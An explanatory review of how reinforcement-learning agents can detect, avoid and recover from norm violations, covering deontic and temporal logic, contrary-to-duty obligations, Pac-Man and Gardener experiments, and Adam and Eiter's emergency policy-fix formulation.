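# Recovering from norm violations in reinforcement learning: the emergency-planning problem and how it has been approached

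## What does it mean for a learning agent to violate a norm?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, learns to favour the behaviour that earns the most reward. Agents that work among people also have to deal with norms, which are rules about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) sorts them into legal norms such as traffic law, social norms such as queueing, and ethical norms such as fairness in decision-making. Unlike a physical limit, a norm can be broken by the agent. A norm violation is any state, action or sequence of states and actions in which the agent does not do what a norm in force requires.

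Researchers use "recovery" to mean either steering an agent out of danger before it breaks a rule, or ending, limiting or repairing a violation after it has happened. Most published work is about the first sense. In both cases, one has to know what the agent has learned, what the norm requires of it, and how to tell when it has violated the norm.

### States, actions and Q-values

In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) use a simple board game they call Gardener. An agent on a grid has to reach a target cell as quickly as possible, moving one cell north, south, east or west at a time. Walls block its way. Some cells hold plants, which don't move, and some hold frogs, which move arbitrarily at every time step. The agent kills any plant or frog it moves onto.

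A state gives the positions of the agent and of every plant and frog on the board. An action is one of the four moves. A transition takes the game from one state to the next, and when there are frogs, the same move in the same state can have several outcomes. Each transition has a reward. In Gardener, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the target and loses a little for each move. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R \rangle$ of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This assumption is harder to satisfy when norms have deadlines.

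A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To find a good one, many methods learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Q-learning, the best-known method, starts from arbitrary estimates in a table and corrects one entry after every step:

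$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward $r$ the agent just received with the best value available from the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference each update closes. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

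However, the table has an entry for every action, not only the best one. Suppose the entries for one cell are 9.0 for north, 8.7 for east, 4.1 for south and 3.8 for west, so the agent's policy is to go north. If someone rules out north because a plant grows there, the table already shows that east is almost as good and south is much worse. Adam and Eiter's method depends on such a ranking.

Ranking actions by Q-value is more reliable for a single deviation than for a long one, because each Q-value is calculated as if the agent returns to its preferred behaviour after one action. The Q-values also don't reflect norms that were absent from training. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of problem in an agent that played Pac-Man. When the rule-checker removed the best move, the next best was sometimes to stop,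 and the agent then stood still until something around it changed.

### Kinds of norm

Deontic logic, the logic of norms, has three basic operators. $O(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory, $F(p)$ that $p$ is forbidden, and $P(p)$ that $p$ is permissible. Logicians usually take obligation as primitive and define the other two from it. $p$ is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, $F(p) := O(\neg p)$, and permissible when its negation is not obligatory, $P(p) := \neg O(\neg p)$.

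Real rule systems also need explicit permissions and rules about what counts as what. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a red light. Drivers may not proceed at one, but in some places they may turn right if it is safe. This explicit permission, called a "strong" permission, is an exception to the prohibition. A machine also has to know that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Similarly, in Gardener, "do not kill" constrains the agent's moves only because moving onto an occupied cell counts as killing. Some obligations, called contrary-to-duty obligations, come into force only when the agent has violated another norm.

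Norms also differ in how they relate to time. A punctual obligation falls due the moment something triggers it, as when a driver has to stop at a red light. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two types of obligation that apply over a period. A maintenance obligation requires a condition to hold at every instant while the obligation is in force, such as keeping a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. An achievement obligation requires a condition to hold at least once before a deadline, such as paying within 30 days of receiving an invoice. A customer violates the first obligation by being overdrawn on any of the 30 days, but violates the second only if the invoice is still unpaid when the 30 days have passed. Prohibitions are mostly maintenance obligations, since they require the agent to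 keep a bad state from ever occurring. Adam and Eiter treat all norms as maintenance norms, which suits "do not kill" but leaves out deadlines.

### How a violation shows

The usual way to detect violations is to label the states. A labelling function assigns to each state the set of simple statements that are true in it, for instance "the agent is on a plant". For a prohibition like "do not kill", the label settles the matter on the spot. As Neufeld notes, such a check needs no model of how the environment behaves. (Predicting violations several moves ahead is another thing, and does need one.)

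Someone has to supply the labels, though, and they need not match what the agent perceives. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that learns from one set of features while an authority judges it by another. Such an agent can break a rule whose terms it cannot observe. Labels are readily available in a computer game, but *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) concedes that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems and suggests that image recognition might provide them.

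Violations of deadlines are harder to identify because an agent's current state doesn't show whether it met the deadline. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives the example of a travelling merchant who must visit the market before sundown. If the merchant is on the road after dark, whether this is a violation depends on where the merchant went earlier in the day, which the merchant's present position doesn't show.

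Their solution is to describe each violation in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at some point, and $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ is. With $\beta$ for the trigger, $\alpha$ for what the norm requires and $\delta$ for the deadline, the three types of obligation have these violation formulas:

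| Obligation | Violation formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ | At some point the trigger is true and the required thing is not |
| Maintenance | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta\,U\,\neg\alpha))$ | After the trigger, the required thing lapses while the norm is still in force |
| Achievement | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha\,U\,\delta))$ | After the trigger, the deadline comes before the required thing does |

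No formula of this logic faithfully expresses "ought", so the formulas describe only what breaking a norm would look like, and the norm itself is stated outside the logic.

A program can turn each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one set of labels per time step and changes its internal state in response. Three states are enough for the merchant: idle, pending and violated. The label "at home" moves the automaton from idle to pending, "at market" moves it back to idle, and "sundown" moves it to violated, but only from pending. The automaton runs alongside the environment, and its state records the one fact about the past that matters for the norm. If the environment state and automaton state are treated as a single state, the Markov assumption holds again and ordinary Q-learning applies.

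This memory makes the number of combined states grow exponentially with the number of norms, so ten norms with three-state automata can multiply the state space by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. It also complicates recovery, because an automaton of this kind never leaves its violated state. Without a correction, it would either continue to indicate a violation that the agent has already ended or miss the next one. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset it after each violation, to the initial state for punctual and achievement obligations and to the previous state for maintenance obligations, which the agent can go on violating. In one of their tests, the merchant has to violate a norm by crossing one dangerous area and can then choose whether to enter another. They report that without the reset, the merchant would not have avoided the second area, since the punishment would have been the same either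 way.

### Three causes of violation

Most experiments on these questions use Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, earns 10 points for each food pellet, loses 1 point per time step, and gets 500 points for clearing the maze. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and costs 500 points. But for a while after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, added the constraint that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, which their agent had to learn from examples. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues made it an explicit norm, called "vegan". This norm conflicts with the reward, because the best possible score in their maze is 2,170 points, but only 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts. Their unconstrained agent ate an average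 of 0.87 blue and 0.87 orange ghosts per game.

The meaning of the milder "vegetarian" norm changes from paper to paper. In the 2022 work of Neufeld and colleagues, Pac-Man may eat any ghost except the blue one, while for Adam and Eiter it may eat only the blue one.

The simplest cause of a violation is a norm added after training. Adam and Eiter imagine a self-driving car that has learned to obey every traffic rule but still overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Once someone adds a norm about overtaking, the same driving becomes a violation. In Gardener, the agent likewise learns the fastest route to the target, which runs over a plant, before the obligation not to kill is added.

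Chance can also cause a violation, as when a frog hops into the cell that the agent is entering. In Pac-Man, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues found positions in which a single norm leaves no compliant move, typically a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. They apply a cautious standard, under which any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as a violation. In one case from their logs, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, the game switched the ghost to "scared" before resolving the collision, and Pac-Man ate it. This was not a violation by the cautious standard, because the ghost was not scared when the agent chose its move. Adam and Eiter would record a violation, because they count the ghosts eaten. In an unpredictable environment, whether there is a violation to recover from can therefore depend on whether violations are defined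 by the agent's choices or by their outcomes.

Norms can also conflict. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined "vegan" with "hungry", an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. A player who reaches 100 points must have broken one of them. One of their two learning algorithms, which gave "hungry" priority as intended, ate about 1.03 ghosts per game and missed the deadline in under 4% of games. The other ate only 0.09 ghosts per game and missed the deadline in about 41% of games. That is roughly half a violation per game, so this agent broke neither norm in at least half its games. It must have failed to reach 100 points in those games, and it won just 18% of its games overall. The formula for a missed deadline is never satisfied if the deadline never comes. An agent with no recorded violations may therefore have complied, or it may have failed at its task before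 the deadline arrived.

Conflicts also differ in their causes. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital faces a conflict created by circumstances, and Neufeld sees no reason to punish the speeding. But if an agent's own earlier actions caused the conflict, some penalty might be right for whatever it does next. Neufeld left the question of how to tell the two cases apart automatically to further research.

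### The cost of retraining

Retraining is the obvious way to add a new norm, but it can take hours. Neufeld and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that if the norms are part of what the agent learns, every change to them means retraining from scratch. In the 2026 experiments of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, agents needed 2.5 million training steps for "vegan" alone and 20 million for the conflicting norms, which took about five hours on one processor core. The researchers also ran 100 trials for each set of norms to find suitable punishments, and trained five policies in each trial. At five hours per policy, that comes to 2,500 core-hours. Many cores can share this work, and someone content with rough punishments could skip most of it, but even one five-hour run is far too long for a car that is on the road when the new rule arrives.

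Adam and Eiter admit that one could retrain the policy in reasonable time for their Gardener examples, so the games themselves do not prove the need for an urgent fix. They use the board game as a stand-in for systems that are expensive to train and cannot simply stop during retraining. Their policy fix is a changed policy that limits further violations and otherwise stays close to what the agent has learned. It is meant as an interim solution until a properly retrained policy is ready.

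## What counts as recovery once a norm has been broken?

The word "recovery" covers four different things. Avoidance means steering away before breaking a norm, such as renewing a library book the day before it is due. Cessation means stopping, so that one violation doesn't turn into several, as when someone talking in a silent reading room goes quiet. Late fulfilment means doing what was due after the deadline, while the obligation is still in force, such as returning an overdue book. Repair means making up for the breach by some other act, such as paying a fine, which the borrower may have to do as well as returning the book. Most people would call the last three recovery, and perhaps avoidance too.

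Recovery before a violation is only avoidance. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) uses "recovery" to mean the point at which a shield hands control back to the system it has been correcting, when no safety rule has been broken.

### Which norms allow which kind of recovery

An agent can avoid violating any norm if it foresees the violation and has an alternative action. What it can do after a violation depends on whether the obligation remains in force. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls an obligation "perdurant" if it stays in force after being violated and non-perdurant if it lapses. His example is an Australian telecommunications code that requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints. A separate clause requires them to do so immediately if the customer complains in person or by telephone, and within two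 working days if the complaint comes by email. A supplier that misses the deadline cannot undo that violation, but must still acknowledge the complaint.

A perdurant obligation is in force from step $n$ to step $m$, with a deadline $k$ in between. Missing the deadline is a violation, but the obligation can still be fulfilled late, between $k$ and $m$. Late fulfilment makes sense only for norms that require something to happen once. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) accordingly treats persistence after violation as a subdivision of achievement obligations. Under a maintenance norm, later conduct can't make up for an instant of non-compliance. If a customer must avoid being overdrawn for 30 days and is overdrawn on day 12, nothing done on day 13 can put that right, but the norm still applies, so the customer can stop violating it.

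| Type of norm | Cessation | Late fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | Nothing left to stop | No |
| Maintenance norm | Yes, for the rest of the period | No |
| Achievement obligation that lapses | Nothing left to stop | No |
| Achievement obligation that persists | Only by fulfilling it late | Yes |

The table omits repair because repair depends on whether the rules provide for it, not on the type of norm. Rules usually provide for it through a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when another norm is violated. Such obligations are common. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) mentions commercial contracts under which a party that delivers late or not at all must inform the other side, replace defective goods or pay a penalty.

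Governatori defines repair by attaching to each obligation $o$ a set of further obligations, $Comp(o)$, that come into force when someone violates $o$. The violation counts as compensated if the violator meets every obligation in the set, or compensates in turn for any it fails to meet. Failing to meet one penalty can therefore trigger a second, and meeting the second compensates for both violations. He notes that a stricter reading would drop this recursion. By his definition, a business process is still compliant if all its violations are compensated. But if the original obligation is perdurant, the violator must still meet it as well as the penalty.

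Some contrary-to-duty obligations don't compensate for the violation that triggers them. Someone who breaks a promise may owe an apology, for example, even if apologizing doesn't make the broken promise all right. The logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot argue in *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996) that these obligations also differ from exceptions. Suppose lecturers must attend a faculty meeting. A rule that the seriously ill need not come is an exception, so a lecturer who stays at home with pneumonia has violated nothing. A rule that anyone who is absent must inform the dean leaves the duty to attend in place, so a lecturer who skips the meeting has violated that duty even if they inform the dean. An agent that confuses the two kinds of rule will either try to recover when it has done nothing wrong or treat a violation as permitted.

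### Why a safety violation is final

Formal verification, the mathematical checking of systems against specifications, has no room for any of the three kinds of recovery after violation. Könighofer and colleagues give the usual definition of a safety property $\varphi$. If $\sigma$ is a finite trace, meaning a record of what has happened so far, and $\sigma'$ is any continuation of it, then

$$\sigma \not\models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \sigma' : \sigma\sigma' \not\models \varphi$$

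If a trace violates a safety property, every extension of that trace violates it too. The bad event must be "irremediable", as Könighofer and colleagues put it. By contrast, a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy a liveness property, so there is no particular moment at which it is violated.

This finality suits the example in their paper, a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads, but it suits norms less well. Prohibitions are safety properties, and so are obligations with deadlines, since a missed deadline stays missed. Once the agent in Gardener has killed one plant, it has broken "never kill" for that game, whether it goes on to kill no more plants or ten more.

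A standard way to train a learning agent on a temporal-logic formula is to look for the policy most likely to satisfy it. After a violation, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, so they all score the same and only the ordinary reward guides the agent. Resetting the checking automaton after each violation avoids this problem, but the formula's meaning doesn't include the reset, which has to be added separately.

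### Can temporal logic express what to do after a violation?

Many tools for safe reinforcement learning already accept linear temporal logic, so in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni examined how far a formula in that logic can specify the desired conduct after a violation.

They first prove that no operator of the logic can behave as "ought" does. Suppose an operator made "$p$ is obligatory" true of exactly the paths that comply with the obligation, and take one such path. The negation, "$p$ is not obligatory", is a permission. No path can violate a permission, so every path complies with it, including this one. The path would then have to satisfy both a formula and its negation. The proof relies on the strong assumption that compliance and truth are the same thing for permissions as well as obligations. The result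 does not rule out using the logic only to describe which paths comply. For the obligation that $p$ whenever $q$, the description is $G(q \rightarrow p)$, where $G$ means "always".

Contrary-to-duty obligations make it harder to say which paths are compliant. The standard example is James Forrester's "gentle murder", in which one ought not to kill, but if one does, one ought to kill gently. Neufeld and colleagues consider two ways of describing compliant paths. Full compliance means violating no norm, while weak compliance means that whenever the agent violates a primary norm, it obeys the matching contrary-to-duty norm.

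Under full compliance, the duty to kill gently is redundant because the only acceptable paths contain no killing. Under weak compliance, a path with a hundred gentle murders is as acceptable as a path with none, so the prohibition on killing is redundant instead, unless another norm depends on it.

They illustrate this with a merchant who, as in the later test of resets, must cross one dangerous area but can avoid a second. If the merchant meets bandits, he should negotiate by handing over the goods. Under a specification of full compliance, the merchant stays at home. Under weak compliance, the best path runs through both areas. They wanted the merchant to cross the first area, negotiate there and go around the second. A rule-checker that filtered the agent's actions one at a time produced this behaviour. The comparison is slightly uneven because the shielding software was not ready and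 the researchers picked the best paths for the temporal-logic specifications by hand. This probably makes little difference in a deterministic game on a small map.

A good counter-argument began as a reply to *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), in which Governatori doubted that temporal logic could model real norms. The paper's example is a fictional privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses the illegal collection if the information is destroyed unread. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless one is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for collecting the personal information, but the company was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal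 professionals, including high court judges, agreed on this without hesitation. Yet the company's conduct satisfied every formula in Governatori's translation of the act into temporal logic.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, trace the problem to the translation, which had turned "permitted" into "will eventually happen". They sort every possible course of events into three classes, with one formula for each. Let $C$ stand for a court order, $A$ for collecting personal information, $D$ for collecting medical information, $B$ for destroying the personal information, and $F$ for "eventually".

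| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $G(C \vee (\neg C \wedge \neg A \wedge \neg D))$ |
| Weakly compliant | $F(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge G(\neg C \wedge A \rightarrow FB) \wedge G(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$ |
| Violating | $F(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg FB)))$ |

The company is correctly classed as violating, and every course of events belongs to exactly one class. One weakness is that $FB$ sets no time limit, so a company could put off destroying the data forever and no observer could ever show that it had failed to destroy it. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a deadline.

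Temporal logic can distinguish repaired violations from unrepaired ones, but a single pass-or-fail test can't separate compliance, repaired violations and unrepaired violations into three classes. A learner that receives one formula therefore has to group repaired violations with one of the other two. If repaired violations fail, the standard is full compliance, and the merchant never leaves home. If they pass, the standard is weak compliance, which permits murder as long as it is done gently. The 2022 argument holds for a single constraint but not for several formulas ranked by preference. Neufeld and colleagues themselves suggest a learner that aims for full compliance and falls back on weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely.

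Governatori had already conceded that he was refuting one formalisation, not the logic itself. He also objected that the logic would contribute nothing, because people would have to work out which courses of events are legal before they could write the right formulas. The 2022 paper partly answers this with an algorithm that derives the formulas from a list of norms by running a theorem prover on every possible combination of labels. This takes exponential time but is done only once, before training. However, the algorithm can deliver only full compliance for contrary-to-duty norms.

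### Chisholm's puzzle

Logicians met the same difficulty much earlier. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out in four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go.

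Nothing seems wrong with these sentences. They are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. But with $g$ for going and $t$ for telling, the obvious translation into standard deontic logic is

$$O(g), \quad O(g \rightarrow t), \quad \neg g \rightarrow O(\neg t), \quad \neg g$$

The first two formulas imply $O(t)$, that Jones ought to tell them, and the last two imply $O(\neg t)$, that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both. Rewriting the second or third formula avoids the contradiction, but then one of Jones's duties is no longer a separate rule. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from the first, and if the second becomes $g \rightarrow O(t)$, it follows from the fourth.

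Another idea is to let obligations conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why few people like it. In its example, someone promises to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if they don't. Even when conflicts are allowed, the logic implies that this person ought both to apologise and not to, and that they have a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

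The trouble comes from how standard deontic logic interprets "ought". It divides possible worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Jones goes to help in all the ideal worlds, but in the actual world he has stayed at home, so the ideal worlds offer no guidance for someone in his position. Calegari and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary town that forbids dogs but requires a fence around any house that has one. The ideal worlds have no dogs and no fences. A house with a dog and a fence is better than a house with a dog and no fence, but both are non-ideal, and a two-way division can't rank one above the other.

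Timing can't solve the problem in every case, because the duties don't always apply at different times. In the promise example, timing may avoid a conflict, since the duty to help applies on Friday and the duty to apologise on Saturday. But Prakken and Sergot point to cases where the breach and the secondary duty coincide. A holiday cottage may have a rule against fences and another that any fence must be white. An owner who puts up a white fence breaks the first rule and keeps the second at the same time. The breach and the secondary duty also coincide in gentle murder and in much of what an agent has to do in traffic.

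### Ranking worlds by degree

The remedy that Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, surveys is to rank worlds from better to worse. A conditional obligation $O(B/A)$, read as "$B$ is obligatory given $A$", holds if $B$ is true in all of the best worlds where $A$ is true:

$$O(B/A) \iff best(A) \subseteq B$$

For Jones, the best world is the one where he goes and tells his neighbours, the worst is the one where he tells them and doesn't go, and the other two lie in between. He ought to go, because he goes in the best world. Given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell them, because the better of the two worlds where he stays at home is the one where he keeps quiet. This ranking makes all four of Chisholm's sentences true together.

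We can then no longer conclude that $B$ is obligatory without qualification just because $A$ is true and "$B$ is obligatory given $A$". If we could, Jones's duty to keep quiet would again clash with the best world. An agent therefore has to know which facts to take as settled. For example, an agent that is running late but could still arrive on time shouldn't be planning its apology. Peter Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) ties what we ought to do to the best world we can "get to" from the one we are in, not to a perfect one. This idea suits a planning agent, since the worlds it can get to are the ones its actions can reach.

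A ranking may also have gaps. Suppose an agent must kill either a frog or a plant, and nobody has decided how the two compare. If "best" means at least as good as every alternative, neither move is best, so the set of best worlds is empty and, by the definition above, everything is obligatory. If "best" only means that nothing is better, both moves qualify and the agent may choose. Parent shows that the two readings agree whenever every pair of worlds is comparable. A designer can avoid the issue by giving each violation a number, but this requires deciding how killing a frog compares with killing a plant, which the norms may not specify.

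### A driving example

Ciabattoni and Neufeld's AIhub article *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives two rules for a self-driving car. The car should always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more space in front.

Suppose the car ahead is 12 metres away and the car behind is only 6. The first norm is already broken, and the self-driving car can't fix this by changing its position, because the two gaps add up to 18 metres and the norm requires 20. Speeding up until the rear gap is 10 metres would cut the front gap to 8. On its own, the car can only slow down, so that it has more room to brake gently later, and wait for the driver behind to drop back.

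Assuming that the gap in front is at least 10 metres, there are four combinations of keeping or not keeping the rear gap and slowing down or not:

| Gap behind | Response | Norms violated | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 m | Holds its speed | None | Joint best |
| At least 10 m | Slows down | None | Joint best |
| Under 10 m | Slows down | Distance | Third |
| Under 10 m | Holds its speed | Distance and slowing down | Worst |

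The top two situations tie because the second norm applies only when the gap is too short, so the car can't violate it while keeping to the first. Neither norm makes it wrong to slow down needlessly, so the agent's ordinary reward for making progress has to break the tie. The ranking gives the right obligations, since the gap is at least 10 metres in all of the best situations, and slowing down is the better response when the gap is shorter.

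A single constraint captures only part of this. "Always keep 10 metres" is false as soon as the other driver comes too close, so it doesn't distinguish between the bottom two rows. "Always slow down when the gap behind is too short" does distinguish between them, but a car that pulls in 5 metres ahead of a lorry and then brakes also satisfies it, just as a gentle murderer satisfies "if you murder, murder gently".

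Separate penalties for the two norms preserve the order. With a penalty of 5 per time step for the short gap and 2 for failing to slow down, the four rows score 0, 0, −5 and −7. A flat penalty of 5, however many norms are broken, would score the last two rows equally and give the car no reason to slow down. Ciabattoni and Neufeld therefore recommend giving each norm its own reward or penalty.

The example also shows that the kinds of recovery can conflict. Slowing down at first shrinks the gap to the car behind, until the other driver reacts. If the penalty grew with every missing metre, the car would be penalized for doing what the second norm requires. An agent that only minimizes the time it spends in violation might speed up instead and end up too close to the car in front.

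### Deliberate and excused violations

An agent that has broken a norm shouldn't always return to compliance right away. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A recovery procedure that immediately slowed the taxi to the limit would restore compliance but could harm the passenger. In another of the paper's examples, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go forward at a green light, and the dog moves the other way because a car is running the red.

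They call an intentional violation "disobedience" and divide it into four types, each requiring a different response from whoever enforces the norms. A taxi that speeds on an empty road just to arrive sooner is disobeying directly and should be sanctioned. The taxi with the sick passenger has a justified exception, so the sanction should be waived. Activists who post banned images of breasts to get a platform to stop treating breastfeeding and cancer checks as explicit content are practising civil disobedience. They should be sanctioned, but the enforcer should also record the case as a sign that the norm may need to change. Someone whose car always speeds, to show that they are rich enough to ignore the fines, is a troll. Their violations should be sanctioned and should not count as evidence for reform.

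An unintentional violation may have an excuse, which explains why obeying was out of the agent's control, whereas a justification gives a reason for not obeying. Most of the violations in Gardener and Pac-Man are excusable, since they come from late norms, chance or conflict. An excuse may spare the agent a penalty, but it is no reason to continue the violation, so the agent should still avoid the next frog. A justification does affect what the agent should do next. The taxi should keep speeding while the emergency lasts and speeding is worth the danger to others, and then slow down.

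Slavkovik and colleagues propose a conceptual design that they haven't built or tested. Its most useful feature for recovery is that the agent gives its reasons and the institution that enforces the norms decides what kind of violation it was. An agent that could approve its own exceptions could get around any norm. But the institution's decision may come long after the taxi has to choose its speed, so someone would need to tell the taxi in advance which emergencies count.

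## How can the search for a way back be stated as a planning problem?

Suppose an agent in Gardener has just killed a plant, and the obligation not to kill is now in force. The agent needs a policy fix, which is a policy that limits further violations and otherwise stays close to the learned one. Adam and Eiter define this fix with a formula that scores every possible policy from the violation onwards.

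### The policy fix

Let $\pi$ be the learned policy, $\Phi$ the maintenance norm and $t$ the time of the violation. The penalty $p(\Phi, s, t')$, which is never negative, is the price of violating $\Phi$ in state $s$ at time $t'$. A policy fix is then a policy $\pi'$ such that

$$\pi' = \mathop{\mathrm{argmin}^{\preceq_Q}}\limits_{\pi'' \in \Pi} \; \max_{\sigma \in Tr(\pi'', t)} \; \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t')$$

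The sum on the right of the formula adds up the penalties along one possible future $\sigma$, starting with the step after the violation. If the violation lasts, as when driving too close to another car, each step it continues adds to the total, so keeping the total low requires ending the violation quickly.

$Tr(\pi'', t)$ is the set of all courses of events that could follow if the agent adopted the candidate policy $\pi''$ at time $t$. There is just one on a board with only plants, but frogs introduce chance, so there are many. Taking the maximum makes the policy's score the total for the worst of them.

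The argmin picks the policy with the lowest score from $\Pi$, the set of all policies. Its superscript $\preceq_Q$ breaks ties in favour of the policy whose actions rank higher in the Q-table. If the move with the highest Q-value kills a plant and the other three lead to harmless routes, those three tie at zero and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value among them. Because Q-values only break ties, the agent chooses a harmless route over one that kills a plant no matter how much reward it gives up. If the worst-case total is zero, Adam and Eiter call the fix strict.

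The tie-break doesn't always select a single policy. One policy ranks above another only if its action is at least as good in every state. Suppose the agent can get around a plant by taking its second-choice action in either the first cell or the third. Each of the two resulting policies is better in one of those cells, so neither ranks above the other. In practice, the solver program settles such cases by adding up preference scores over the steps of the plan.

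Totals can also be infinite. If an agent never stops and can't avoid violations altogether, the penalties for killing one frog a day and for killing one an hour both add up to infinity, so they count as equal under the formula. This problem doesn't arise if the agent stops at its target. Otherwise, a designer can make the penalties shrink over time, which the definition allows, or limit how far ahead the sum runs.

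### What happens to the first violation

The sum starts after $t$, so it leaves out the violation that prompted the search. Counting that violation wouldn't change which policy is chosen, since the plant is dead under all of them and every total would rise equally. But leaving it out also means that nothing in the formula makes up for it, so a policy fix can end a violation and avoid new ones but doesn't repair the damage already done.

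Someone who wants repair would have to add it as another norm, such as a duty to replant after a kill. The penalty depends only on the norm, the current state and the time, so the state would need a record of the kill, like the one the automaton kept for the travelling merchant.

The formula doesn't require a violation at time $t$. Adam and Eiter assume that one has happened, and by default they compute a new fix at every time step. The same calculation would steer an agent with no past violations around its first plant, so their recovery is mathematically the same as avoidance, except that it starts after a violation.

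### Weighing violations against reward

Putting the norm first can leave an agent safe but useless, for instance if it avoids every frog and never reaches its target. Adam and Eiter therefore define a second version, the utility-based policy fix, which subtracts the worst-case penalty from the expected reward:

$$\pi' = \mathop{\mathrm{argmax}}\limits_{\pi'' \in \Pi} \left[\, r(\pi'', s_t, t) - \max_{\sigma \in Tr(\pi'', t)} \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t') \right]$$

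Here $r(\pi'', s_t, t)$ is the reward the agent can expect from time $t$ onwards. The Q-ranking no longer appears, so the learned preferences matter only through this estimate. Violations are now weighed against reward, so an agent may commit one if the reward is large enough. The experiments use this version, partly so that the agent doesn't get stuck when no strict fix exists.

The formula averages over chance for reward but takes the worst case for penalties. Suppose plan A passes a frog that steps into the agent's path with probability 1/4, while plan B is safe but earns 2 less reward. Let $w$ be the penalty for a kill and $R$ the expected reward of plan A. Plan A scores $R - w$, because in the worst case the frog dies, and plan B scores $R - 2$. The agent should choose B once $w$ exceeds 2. If the formula used the expected penalty instead, plan A would score $R - w/4$, and B would win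 only for $w$ above 8. With a penalty of 5, the two formulas give opposite advice. (Under the original policy fix, B wins for any positive $w$.)

The worst-case formula doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. If the frog stepped out only once in a thousand times, the worst-case formula would still need only a $w$ above 2, while the expected-penalty formula would need a $w$ above 2,000. Leaving out likelihood can also make the agent reckless. If every available plan passes a frog, a plan with a 1/4 chance of a kill and one with a 3/4 chance carry the same penalty, and the agent takes whichever earns more. However, the worst-case formula can be used without knowing any probabilities. Adam and Eiter's model of the environment lists only the possible next states for each action, so an expected penalty can't be calculated from it.

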